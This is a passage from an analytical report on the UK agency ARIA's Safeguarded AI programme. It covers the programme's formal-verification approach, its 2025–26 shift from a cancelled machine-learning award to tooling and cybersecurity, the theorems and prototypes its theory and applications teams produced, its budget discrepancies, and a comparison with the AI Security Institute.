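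Step 4 of Dalrymple's plan, finding proofs, is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was. But these achievements needed little or no modelling of the outside world. Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers, and mathematicians had agreed on its statement for centuries. A program runs on a computer that people designed and documented. An electricity network is harder to model because it depends on the weather, ageing equipment and millions of customers.

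Even for software, the model in a proof can differ from the computer that runs the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 test in which a programmer gave an AI agent the zlib code without its proofs and told it to look for bugs. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of the program that opens archive files, for which nobody had written a specification. The other was in the underlying software that runs every Lean program, which the proofs had assumed to be correct. Critics had predicted these two failures, a missing specification and a false assumption about the world, for the gatekeeper.

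The checker in step 5 can also have bugs. Trail of Bits, a security company, found one that let a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass in Lean. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and mattered only if the user also chose to trust the compiler, a much larger program that turns code into machine instructions. Users could have Lean list this extra assumption. The Lean team fixed the bug within five days. Different programmers have now written several kernels, so people can check an important proof with more than one.

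Specifications have become easier to write for small, well-defined problems. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to write them for programming exercises. Its success rate with four attempts per exercise rose from 14% to 84%. But these exercises came with clear descriptions and test cases, and experts still found errors in 21 of the 300 AI-written examples they reviewed, all of which had passed automatic checks. Nine of the errors were misunderstandings shared by two versions of the same specification, so a proof that the versions agreed could not have revealed them.

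AI can also help people work out what they want. A system that Lahiri describes looks for ambiguous cases in an instruction and asks the user about them. If the instruction is to find the items two lists share, it might ask whether an item that appears twice in both should appear twice in the answer. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Such questions address a weakness of the 2024 plan, but only if the user knows the right answer. An engineer may not know how an electricity network should respond to a rare combination of faults.

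World models have seen no comparable breakthrough. AI can write equations quickly, but somebody still has to find out whether they describe the real system, and there is no equivalent of a small proof checker for that. In its revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA expected trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI took over the proofs, and planned tools to help people examine both. The original design is most likely to work for software, computer chips and perhaps parts of an electricity network, which people built and whose behaviour they can measure. It is much less likely to work for an AI that talks to the public or invents new biology, but Dalrymple's hope of making superhuman AI safe depended on eventually covering such cases too.

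## The 2025–26 change of course toward tooling and cybersecurity

By late 2025 AI was improving so quickly that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of Dalrymple's plan, shortly before it was due to choose who would do the work. Over the following year it moved the money to mathematical tools, dropped a second round of projects on power grids and other physical systems, and put £22 million into cybersecurity. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as programme director and still runs the programme.

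### From the cancelled call to the new thesis

The machine-learning organisation would have received the programme's largest award. When ARIA opened the competition on 2 April 2025, it planned to pay up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing detailed proposals. It would then give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, which would do all the machine-learning work in the original design. Because others could misuse the results, ARIA wanted the winner to have excellent security and a careful process for deciding what to release. It warned applicants that it might fund none of them.

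The £18 million round opened in June, with a deadline of 1 October. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple described how the round ended. With the deadline close, he told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably reject every applicant. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that he could. He agreed, and Gur approved the decision on a call.

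ARIA then reviewed the applications work. Nine teams were developing uses for the technology, and Oxford researchers led two of them, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let all nine finish their projects but cancelled the second phase, in which a few teams would have built products for real use. By May 2026 Dalrymple had become the programme's technical adviser. ARIA said this was his own decision after launching the programme and establishing its technical foundations, and gave no other reason.

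That month Ammann published a second version of the programme thesis, in which ARIA confirmed that it had moved the £18 million to tooling. She also renumbered the technical areas, so "TA2", which had meant machine learning, now means applications. On 20 May ARIA invited cybersecurity proposals, offering £20 million for three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers to test their work. It eventually backed eight projects with £22 million and is still accepting applications from builders.

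ARIA has also moved the programme out of Mathematics for Safe AI, the opportunity space that Dalrymple created. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists it under Trust Everything, Everywhere, alongside a programme called Scaling Trust. The move probably happened in autumn 2026, because Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, an applicant notice with a 31 October deadline, still listed the programme under Mathematics for Safe AI. There is no sign that the move affected any contract or budget.

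### Why ARIA changed the plan

Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected at that point. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, had also exceeded expectations. He therefore expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the skills that ARIA was about to pay a special organisation to develop.

ARIA's second reason was the availability of powerful AI. It had planned the applications work on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but in 2026 it wrote that the pace of progress had falsified this hypothesis. Availability matters because a gatekeeper protects people only if the AI behind it has no other way to act, and somebody who can use comparable AI without restrictions has little reason to accept a gatekeeper.

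The original plan also needed rival companies and countries to cooperate. In ARIA's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple assumed that people expected AI with safety guarantees to need 30 years of research and to deliver only 3% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. He hoped a successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%. In his model, rivals would then have a reason to agree to wait. But 13 years is a long time to wait if AI is improving faster than its developers expected. By May 2026 ARIA thought timely international agreement had become less likely, and it decided to focus on making society harder to damage.

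ARIA supported its claim about AI progress with data. It offered no evidence about international agreement, though few people would have thought agreement likely. The 2024 thesis had a section on working with other countries through joint workshops, research visits and shared information, which the new thesis omits.

### A toolkit for many AI agents

ARIA originally meant its open-source tools for AI that controls physical systems, but it now wants AI agents to use them to write and verify a wider range of software and hardware. ARIA gave applicants an example based on WireGuard, a widely used method of encrypting connections between computers. If a company uses WireGuard to link its employees' laptops to its servers, the network's control software has to make every server stop accepting an employee's laptop when she leaves. An attacker who has stolen the laptop will look for a server that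 still has the old settings.

To rule this out, a team would specify that only authorised devices can find or reach a server. AI agents would write the control software and prove that this remains true after every change, such as adding a device, replacing a key or removing an employee. The proof would still depend on WireGuard's encryption working and on the company having identified its employees correctly.

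The tooling work has four strands:

- **Theory.** Researchers are looking for a common mathematical language for very different systems. An electricity network, for example, combines switches that are on or off with currents that vary continuously and demand that is partly random, and engineers usually describe these in separate languages. ARIA compares its ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory on which SQL and most business databases rest.
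- **Infrastructure.** Programmers are building something like a database for models, specifications and proofs. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and after a change it would recheck only what the change affected. Many agents could work on their own copies at once. If two of them made incompatible changes, the system would identify the rule that the combination broke, whereas ordinary version-control software only shows which lines of text differ.
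- **Interaction between people and AI.** Designers are developing ways to show reviewers the unusual cases and hidden assumptions in a specification, so that a few people can supervise many agents.
- **Social questions.** Researchers are studying how the people whom a system affects should agree on acceptable risks, and who should be accountable for it. They also want a regulator to be able to check a company's proof without seeing its trade secrets.

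The theory is the most speculative strand, and the cybersecurity projects may not need it. Modelling control software for a private network does not involve currents or weather, so existing languages may be enough. Under the timetable that ARIA published in 2025, programmers would also finish the infrastructure and interfaces in August or September 2027, only shortly before the cybersecurity projects end that November. ARIA accepts this because it treats the tooling as a long-term bet and wants the cybersecurity teams to use whatever already works. But those teams' success would mainly show that AI-assisted verification is practical, and would provide little evidence on whether ARIA's own toolkit was worth building.

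### HACMS, the American precedent

ARIA's main evidence that proofs can stop hackers comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher led it before she became ARIA's chief executive. Researchers built vehicle software from formally verified parts, including the operating-system core seL4, which keeps programs apart so that an attacker who takes over one cannot use it to reach the others. A separate team of expert hackers then tried to break in. In one test, on a helicopter that could carry a pilot, the hackers started with control of the camera software but could not reach the flight controls.

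HACMS showed that verified software could withstand skilled attackers in a real machine, but producing such software remained laborious. According to ARIA, the proofs for seL4 took about 27 person-years and covered 9,300 lines of code, which works out at roughly 340 lines per person per year.

ARIA is betting that AI has removed most of this cost. It cited a 2025 test in which ordinary AI models were given 12,504 specifications and had to write programs with proofs that they met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. The test did not measure whether the models could write the specifications themselves.

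AI has also made attacks easier. ARIA noted that one of Anthropic's models found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that another found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), an open letter to potential applicants, argued that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally. But defenders also have to install each fix, often on old machines they cannot easily switch off, and attackers can use the delay. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws in advance.

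Her argument covers only attacks that exploit faulty code, not those that rely on an employee giving away a password, a badly configured server or a supplier that hackers have already compromised. ARIA estimated that proofs could address 30–40% of cybercrime losses. By that estimate, most of the losses would remain even if all software were flawless.

The new projects borrow HACMS's division into builders and attackers but work much faster. A team spends six weeks building and verifying something, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the team spends another week studying the results and choosing its next target. Teams have time for about seven of these cycles before the end of November 2027. Each team has two to four people and can spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to about £1.4 million of a typical £3 million award over seven cycles.

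One project aims to contain AI agents, and another to protect code on millions of Android devices. ARIA requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs but lets them keep ownership of the software. It also judged applicants on whether anyone was likely to use the results. Without a customer like the Department of Defense, ARIA's teams may have more trouble getting their work adopted than DARPA's did, even if the proofs are easier.

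### Where the £59 million goes

The table compares the plan before the cancellation with the revised programme. Most figures are the maximum amounts in ARIA's funding calls, so teams may have received less.

| Part of the programme | Before (£ million) | After (£ million) | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 5.4 | 5.4 | £1.9 million of this is an estimate for the second year |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | 14.2 | 14.2 | Final awards |
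| Social questions | 3.4 | 3.4 | Final awards |
| Extra money for tooling | – | 18.0 | How the four strands share it |
| Machine learning: proposal grants | 1.0 | 1.0 | How many teams took part |
| Machine learning: main award | 18.0 | – | – |
| Physical-world applications, first phase | 5.4 | 5.4 | Cost of any extensions |
| Physical-world applications, second phase | Unknown | – | ARIA had not announced a budget |
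| Cybersecurity | – | 22.0 | Sum for each project; later awards |
| **Total of known amounts** | **47.4** | **69.4** | |

The original amounts left £11.6 million of the £59 million for the second phase of applications and anything else. The revised amounts exceed the £59 million ARIA still advertises by £10.4 million, and any further cybersecurity awards will increase the total.

Several explanations are possible. ARIA may have paid out much less than the maximum on some of the earlier calls, counted some money under two headings, or raised the budget without changing the advertised figure.

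It is also unclear who received the extra £18 million for tooling. ARIA lists no separate competition for it, and at the handover from Dalrymple to Ammann it said funding for existing tooling teams would not change. Yet by May 2026 it described the tooling work as fully funded. It may have expanded some contracts before the handover. ARIA's freedom to move money quickly is useful, but ARIA is a public body exempt from freedom of information law, so it should publish a clearer account of where the money went.

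### The case that it was good management

ARIA gave its programme directors the power to stop work that no longer made sense, and Dalrymple used it. He expected that the £18 million would pay for abilities AI companies would soon develop anyway. Within a year, AI models were writing proofs millions of lines long, so he was right about at least that part of the work. Stopping before the award was also much cheaper than stopping afterwards. Dalrymple explained the decision under his own name, and his reasons were mostly technical.

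But the £18 million would also have paid for the organisation to work on world models and on reasoning reliably about uncertainty, where progress has been much less dramatic than in proofs. Ammann acknowledges in her thesis that the benefits of AI agents still depend partly on how reliable the agents are.

ARIA also did not create the institution it had hoped for. In April 2025 it had thought these abilities so open to misuse that only an organisation with exceptional security and governance should develop them, but companies are now developing them under their own rules. Dalrymple even hoped that the companies would use ARIA's toolkit to train their models, since a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than ordinary tests. He called this "a win-win", which it might be, but he did not explain what would replace the safeguards that ARIA had considered essential seven months earlier.

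ARIA could perhaps have seen the problem sooner. Its April call required applicants for the £18 million to predict how much general AI progress alone would improve their results. If ARIA had made its own prediction first, it might not have invited applications.

### A less ambitious safety goal

Dalrymple originally wanted to control what a powerful AI could do. ARIA's new approach strengthens the computers and infrastructure that such an AI, or a person using it, might attack. A verified firewall can keep an AI out of a power station's network, but it can't stop the AI from giving dangerous advice or manipulating the station's staff.

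So the programme has given up a large part of its original goal, and ARIA has said so publicly. Its move to another opportunity space also suggests this change. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* starts from the belief that future AI could transform or threaten human civilisation, and that testing will not be enough to make it safe. The programme's current page is mainly about correct software and resilience.

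The new direction keeps some of the programme's original aims. The 2024 thesis already included "large-scale civilisational resilience" as a defence against AI systems that escape human control. ARIA still intends to verify electricity networks, medical devices and other physical systems once the tools are good enough, and it is considering another call for applications in 2027. The cybersecurity call also covered the computers that run AI models, where a flaw could let someone steal or tamper with a model.

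The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so it is unlikely to return to its original goal. If a call opened that year, teams would have only months to work unless ARIA extended the deadline. Dalrymple's hope of making superhuman AI safe to release now depends on what others later build with the tools. Dropping the original goal may still have been right, because a gatekeeper that the main AI developers refuse to use would protect very few people.

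### Was the change political?

Governments were also turning from AI safety to security. AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, nine months before ARIA announced the cancellation. In October 2026 the government announced a package of AI spending that included £130 million for cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts two-thirds of the £621 million in itemised funding as going to security programmes. A programme on verified cyber defence fits these priorities much better than one meant to persuade the world to put AI behind gatekeepers.

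ARIA's published accounts of the change show no sign of ministerial pressure. Dalrymple named four people, including himself, who took part in the decision to cancel the machine-learning work, and all of them worked for ARIA. The October 2026 package came eleven months later, so it cannot have caused the change, although officials were already known to be interested in cybersecurity before then.

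The technical reasons for choosing cybersecurity are also enough to explain the choice without a political one. Software is much easier to model than an electricity network or a human body, researchers find out quickly whether a defence works, and HACMS had already produced results. In November 2025 Dalrymple was thinking of a verified firewall as the first demonstration. He pointed out that power grids and air traffic control now send data over the internet that they once sent through dedicated wires.

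Fisher may have had more influence than any minister. ARIA had already chosen her as its next chief executive when Dalrymple mentioned her work on HACMS in his interview. While she was still at RAND, an American research institute, she had discussed using formal methods to protect infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A programme director might reasonably have expected her to like a plan that resembled her best-known project. There is no direct evidence that this affected the decision. If it did, the influence came from inside ARIA, since its chair, not a minister, had chosen her.

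Politics could still have had a subtler effect. The account of the decision comes from the people who made it, and they could have been influenced by what the government favoured without mentioning it or even noticing. Evidence that several unrelated ARIA programmes had turned to security at the same time, with weaker technical reasons, would be more worrying than this one case.

Whatever the motive for the change, ARIA can now defend Safeguarded AI to the Treasury as protection for hospitals and power stations, which is easier than defending research on a danger that many politicians doubt. But a minister could also justify directing ARIA on national security grounds more easily than in 2024, because ARIA described critical infrastructure as essential to national security in its call for proposals.

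### What it cost the researchers

Freedom from ministers did not give researchers a stable programme. Those who had prepared to run the machine-learning organisation had the most reason to complain. If ARIA paid five teams, each with one or two people working for three and a half months, together they spent between one and a half and three person-years planning for an award that nobody won. Some had probably begun designing a new charity, with its own governing board and security rules. Teams without a grant could also apply for the £18 million, and any that prepared bids would have done so at their own expense.

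ARIA had warned applicants that it would make no award if it did not have enough confidence in any team. An applicant could reasonably have accepted that risk without expecting ARIA to abandon the whole subject before choosing a team.

The nine applications teams lost less, because ARIA honoured their existing contracts. ARIA had always planned to narrow the work to between two and four areas in July 2026, so many of the teams would not have reached the second phase. But they had joined partly for the chance to turn a study into a working product. One team had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and was working with industrial partners when it lost the chance of second-phase funding. ARIA said it might extend a small number of projects that had made exceptional progress.

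The tooling teams also lost a partner, although their contracts did not change. Under the 2025 timetable, the machine-learning organisation would have approved their requirements in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of their code in the summer of 2027. In its new thesis, ARIA lists maintenance of the toolkit among its unanswered questions. Unmaintained open-source software soon becomes incompatible with other software, so losing the planned maintainer could matter more to the programme's legacy than the cancelled award.

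The cybersecurity teams accepted from the start that they would have to agree a new target with ARIA every eight weeks. All the projects end in November 2027, so a team that joins late gets no extra time.

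## What the funded projects have produced

By late 2026, researchers in Safeguarded AI had proved new theorems, written prototype software and modelled medicine supply chains. ARIA was still building the toolkit that should bring this work together, and the cybersecurity projects had just begun. Most of the results so far come from the theory teams.

### What ARIA funded

ARIA has backed about 50 projects, plus a handful of teams that wrote proposals for the cancelled machine-learning work.

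| Part of the programme | Projects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 | 15 active, 7 closed |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | 3 to 6 planned | Contracts unchanged when the director changed in 2026 |
| Social questions | 6 | Contracts unchanged when the director changed in 2026 |
| Physical-world applications | 9 | First phase runs to its planned end; second phase cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | 8 | Active |
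| Machine-learning proposals | Up to 5 | Main award cancelled |

ARIA planned 10 to 16 theory projects but funded 22. They shared at most £5.4 million, so the average project received no more than about £245,000. Universities lead 16 of them, including one in Pisa and two in Tallinn. Two independent researchers, a small company and three research organisations lead the other six. Three of these six have closed, compared with four of the 16 at universities. A project may have closed because its contract ended rather than because it failed.

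ARIA chose two university teams and four research or policy organisations to work on social questions. Their subjects range from AI that obeys the law to ways of combining people's conflicting views about safety.

For physical-world applications, ARIA (2024) planned a first phase of ten teams and a second phase worth £8.4 million. It funded nine first-phase teams. The known amounts in the original plan, including the £8.4 million, total £55.8 million of the £59 million.

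### Certificates for things that must keep happening

The danger scores in Dalrymple's plan can show that a system will probably never reach an unsafe state. But engineers also need to show that some things will keep happening, such as a battery being recharged, for as long as the network runs. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads a theory project on certificates for such requirements.

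He had started this work before ARIA chose its first teams. In May 2024, *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy) presented the first certificate of this kind that covers a very broad class of requirements. The certificate worked only for systems that meet the requirement with probability 1, and few real systems are that reliable.

With ARIA's support, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, extended the method to other probabilities. Their main theorem concerns requirements that do not depend on how a system starts, only on what it does in the long run. For any such requirement and any margin ε above zero, there is a set of states with two properties:

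- If the system stays in the set for ever, it meets the requirement with probability 1.
- The probability of staying in the set is at most ε below the probability of meeting the requirement, and never above it.

An engineer can therefore split the problem in two, using a danger score to limit the chance of leaving the set and the 2024 certificate to show that the system meets the requirement if it stays inside. If the system has finitely many states, ε can be zero. The engineer can convert requirements that do depend on the start, such as reaching a target at least once, by adding to the model a small memory of what has happened so far.

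They wrote a prototype that searches for the certificates automatically and tried it on textbook problems. In one, a gambler starts with 10 units, and each bet wins a unit with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49. The exact chance that he eventually loses everything is (49/51)^10, or about 67.0%. The prototype searched for a polynomial danger score, and higher-degree polynomials gave better results but took longer.

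| Degree of polynomial | Proven range for the chance of ruin | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.0% to 67.1% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 54.5% to 67.1% | 9.9 |
| 4 | 60.1% to 67.1% | 24.0 |
| 5 | 62.1% to 67.1% | 88.2 |

The researchers wrote a certificate by hand that proved a minimum of 67.02%, much closer to the true value than the prototype's best minimum. The prototype also took between 0.7 and 13 seconds to choose settings that made simple controllers meet a target probability. The researchers said that existing tools could not handle their examples. However, only one number changes in the gambler's problem, compared with thousands in an electricity network.

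The theory still had a gap: a system could meet its requirement without having a certificate of the kind that software can search for. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) closed this gap for systems whose possible states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. If such a system meets its requirement with probability 1, a certificate exists. If the probability is lower, there are certificates that prove a figure as close to it as desired.

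The running example is a casino that gives each gambler $1 and lets him bet $1 at a time on a fair coin. He can borrow without limit, but while he is in debt the coin favours the casino, and he wins, say, only 45% of the time. The casino wants to know whether he will end up in debt for ever.

He will. The fair coin is certain to put him in debt eventually, although the average wait is infinite. Once he owes $1, his chance of ever getting out is 45/55, or about 82%. He has only a 13% chance of getting out ten times, and no chance of doing so for ever. To certify this, the casino has to show that:

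1. from any amount of debt, his chance of becoming solvent again is at most some fixed number below 1;
2. wherever he is now, he is certain to be in debt at some later time.

Abate and Ichtchenko proved that conditions like these are always sufficient, and that every system that meets its requirement has suitable regions to use in them. This is an advance because a failed search no longer suggests that there might be nothing to find, but it doesn't make the search faster.

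### Building a safe system from safe parts

Ten batteries with 100 possible charge levels each have 10^20 combined states, far too many to check one by one. Checking each battery separately would involve only 1,000 states, but would miss how batteries on the same network affect one another. Computer scientists have long dealt with this by "assume-guarantee" reasoning, in which they prove something about each part's behaviour as long as the other parts meet certain assumptions.

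Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, used category theory to give one set of rules for many kinds of system. In the simplest case, a part passes if two statements are true:

1. If it is in a safe state and its input meets the assumption, its next state is safe.
2. If it is in a safe state, its output meets the guarantee.

The engineer then checks that the guarantees of all the parts, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply each part's assumption. If they do, the whole system is safe.

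A battery might keep its voltage within range as long as a heater draws less than 5 kilowatts, while the heater draws less than 5 kilowatts as long as the voltage is within range. The proof avoids circularity by working forward in time. If both start in a safe state, their present outputs meet each other's assumptions, so both will be safe at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to each step after that.

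Capucci and Myers proved that the same pattern works for systems with random changes and for systems described by differential equations. For the latter, they developed a new way to combine Lyapunov functions, which are scores used to show that a system will settle and stay close to its resting state if disturbances are small. They also showed when a proof about a simplified model carries over to a more detailed one.

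This is closer to what Dalrymple needed for an electricity network than a certificate for a single gambler is. But the researchers concentrated on the abstract algebra and left practical implementation to later work, so their paper doesn't show how much time the method would save on a real network, or how often engineers would fail to find assumptions and guarantees that fit together.

### The search for a common language

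ARIA wanted the theory teams to produce "a single artefact" as well as separate papers. The artefact was to be a roughly dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would write models, specifications and certificates. David Jaz Myers, who leads a project at Topos Research UK, was to combine the teams' ideas.

That plan seems to have been too ambitious. In November 2025 John Baez, who helped invent some of the mathematics involved, wrote in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* that ARIA had cut all but a few teams off from the main project and left them free to do what they wanted. By his account, the remaining work consisted of software for programming with category theory, Myers's general theory of how to build systems from smaller ones, and example applications. Myers and several colleagues were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole approach by September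 2026.

Baez was not a member of the programme and apologised in advance for any errors. His account is consistent with ARIA's list, which shows 15 theory projects still active, because a team can keep its contract without contributing to the common language. If he was right, ARIA spent its first year or so supporting many possible foundations and then chose one. That is a sensible way to run an uncertain project, but much of the theory ARIA paid for may never enter the toolkit.

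The Topos Institute also has modelling software called CatColab. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Topos was showing the programme's researchers how to build models in it. Baez thought software based on very general mathematics would be more flexible and easier to verify. He reported that ARIA provided most of the funding for Topos's British branch, but this does not necessarily mean that ARIA paid for CatColab. The demonstration shows only that the software ran, not that engineers would choose it over their existing tools.

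### Medicines and electricity

The applications teams had to find out whether anybody wanted AI with safety guarantees. HASH, a start-up, leads SAILS, a project on medicine supply chains. According to ARIA, its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, then built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described and identified the most promising uses for the technology. The team is now developing products with industrial partners.

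The interviews are useful because they could have shown that companies had no interest in guarantees, or that their real problems were different. But ARIA's description comes from a page promoting the programme and gives no figures for money saved or medicines delivered sooner. And people who say in interviews that they would like safer AI may be unwilling to pay for it.

An Oxford team is working on a problem closer to Dalrymple's original example. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its power system over the next decade. If they all adjusted their demand at the right moments, they would provide as much flexibility as several large power stations. One central computer could not easily direct so many devices, so the team is training many AI controllers to coordinate with one another. According to the project's web page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*,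 network operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

The team set out to create test problems of increasing difficulty, build a platform for training and comparing controllers, and then connect the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper. It has reported two results from 2026: GradMAP, a training method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the limits of the network, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help to stabilise the grid by rapidly adjusting how much power their processors use. Both could be valuable, but the team's summaries describe better control and do not mention a proof that the control is safe. ARIA dropped the gatekeeper, which was supposed to supply that proof, while the project was under way.

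### A year before the deadline

In 2024 Dalrymple wanted to disprove three sceptical claims. So far ARIA's projects have disproved none of them.

One objection to the programme was that nobody can specify formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The programme's theorists have made it possible to state and prove more kinds of requirement, but they have tested their methods on mathematical examples involving gamblers and random walks. When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work, it gave up on testing whether verified controllers could compete economically. The SAILS interviews suggest that some companies might use such controllers, but the teams that would have built the products lost their second phase.

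The programme is unfinished by ARIA's revised aims, but not necessarily behind. ARIA says it is still building and testing the toolkit. It names no AI company or regulator that uses the results, though it would have good reason to. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses them, because people can use published theorems and open-source software without telling ARIA.

Even if the infrastructure and interface teams finish on time, outside engineers will have only about four months to try the complete toolkit while ARIA is still paying people to fix it. Programmers often discover what is wrong with a new tool only when other people start to use it, so ARIA would learn more by releasing an incomplete version early in 2027 than a polished one in the autumn.

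The programme will also be hard to judge fairly. Each year ARIA evaluates work that it chose and paid for itself. Academic referees are more independent, but they consider whether a theorem is correct and new, not whether it will make anybody safer. A more informative test would be to have engineers with no connection to ARIA verify the same system with the toolkit and with the best existing alternatives, then compare how long they took and how many errors they missed.

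### Would the research have happened anyway?

In his thesis, Dalrymple repeated ARIA's rule that a programme should pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". A critic could argue that mathematicians would have proved most of these theorems with funding from elsewhere.

The critic has a good case on the certificates. Giacobbe and his colleagues had published their first major result before ARIA awarded any grants. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), apparently by a separate group, presented other certificates for the same problem in May 2025, a month after Giacobbe's group published its ARIA-funded paper on probabilities. If the second group did not have ARIA funding, a solution would have appeared at almost the same time without the programme.

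Some of the work on diagrams as a language for logic and programming also began before ARIA existed. *A Diagrammatic Basis for Computer Programming* (2025) thanks students at a 2022 school for discussions at an early stage of the project, and lists Italian, European Union and British research council funding alongside ARIA's. The related papers *The calculus of neo-Peircean relations* (2025) and *Convex Biproducts, Stochastic Matrices and Tape Diagrams* (2026) also had Italian and EU funding, and the first had Estonian funding too. The other funders of *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026) were the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the US Air Force.

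A list of funders does not show whose money was essential. A fellowship may pay a professor's salary whatever she studies, while a smaller grant pays for the assistant who does most of the work on a particular paper. Still, these researchers evidently had other sources of funding.

Researchers without a university post can more plausibly claim that nobody else would have funded them. Capucci worked partly as an independent researcher, and Myers's institute depended on ARIA for most of its British funding. Their paper on combining safe parts lists only ARIA grants. ARIA is also right that very little research money had gone into quantitative safety guarantees for AI as a whole, but other funders had supported much of the underlying mathematics for decades.

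The programme may have contributed more by bringing these people together. Capucci and Myers, both category theorists, thank Giacobbe and Roy, who work on verification, and David Corfield, who leads an ARIA project on the philosophy of category theory. A research council funding them separately would have had less reason to introduce them. Speed could also matter, since a theorem proved two years early is worth more if AI is improving quickly. But AI has become so good at mathematics that it might soon have found some of these proofs itself.

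So the critic is probably right about many of the individual theorems, but less likely to be right about the attempt to combine them into one usable system, because no other funder was trying to do that on this scale. But ARIA has not finished the common language and the toolkit for that system, so its best argument for having spent the money depends on what the remaining teams deliver in 2027.

Theory applicants told ARIA what they would do without its money, and their answers could help to settle the question. ARIA could publish an anonymised summary of them, then look up what the rejected applicants went on to do. If most of them proved similar theorems with other funding, the critic would be right about the theory projects too.

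## ARIA and the AI Security Institute when governments changed

Like ARIA, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British public body that pays for AI safety research. Its main work is testing advanced AI models and, unlike ARIA, it has no Act of its own. Rishi Sunak's government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Until July 2026 it was part of DSIT, with no separate legal existence. Both bodies have been through a change of governing party and the abolition of DSIT, so comparing them gives some idea of how much ARIA's legal protection has mattered.

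### The 2024 election and AISI's new name

When Labour won the July 2024 election, it inherited two organisations that Conservative governments had created. A Conservative minister had appointed Clifford and Gur, and both were still in post four months after the election, when they testified to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Labour ministers later reappointed Clifford for a term that would have run until August 2030.

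Labour also became more relaxed about ARIA's secrecy. In July 2025 a Labour minister told the Lords that ARIA was committed to transparency and regularly published information about its programmes. A peer pointed out that freedom of information law still did not cover the agency, and that Labour's front bench had taken a different position on the ARIA bill when in opposition (*ARIA: Scoping Our Planet Programme*, a record of the exchange). The change helped ARIA, but ministers of any party tend to support freedom of information less once they are in office.

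AISI survived the election as well, but Labour changed it more. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He also announced a new team on the criminal misuse of AI, which would work with the Home Office, and presented the changes as a way to help the economy grow. He did not need a vote in Parliament, as he would have to rename ARIA, whose name is in the Act. He had no power to create a team inside ARIA.

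The new name suggested that AISI would spend more time on crime and national security, and perhaps less on whether people could keep control of powerful AI. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*, AISI's interim director by early 2026 was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. That fits the new emphasis, although an AI expert from the intelligence agencies could also have been a natural choice under the old name. But AISI continued to support research on controlling AI, and started a fund for it five months after Kyle's speech.

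### The Alignment Project and ARIA's part in it

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK government announced that the fund had over £15 million. Its backers included ARIA, UKRI, Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon's cloud business, the AI company Anthropic and several philanthropic funders.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that both companies joined the coalition in February 2026 and that OpenAI promised £5.6 million. The AI Security Institute then announced its first 60 grants and put total funding at £27 million, about 80% more than seven months earlier. Researchers from any discipline could receive up to £1 million, and the average grant was about £450,000.

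The money AISI could offer safety researchers grew even after a minister took "Safety" out of its name. But OpenAI alone provided nearly half of the extra £12 million, so the increase is weaker evidence of what British ministers were willing to pay. The fund is also separate from AISI's spending on its own staff and tests.

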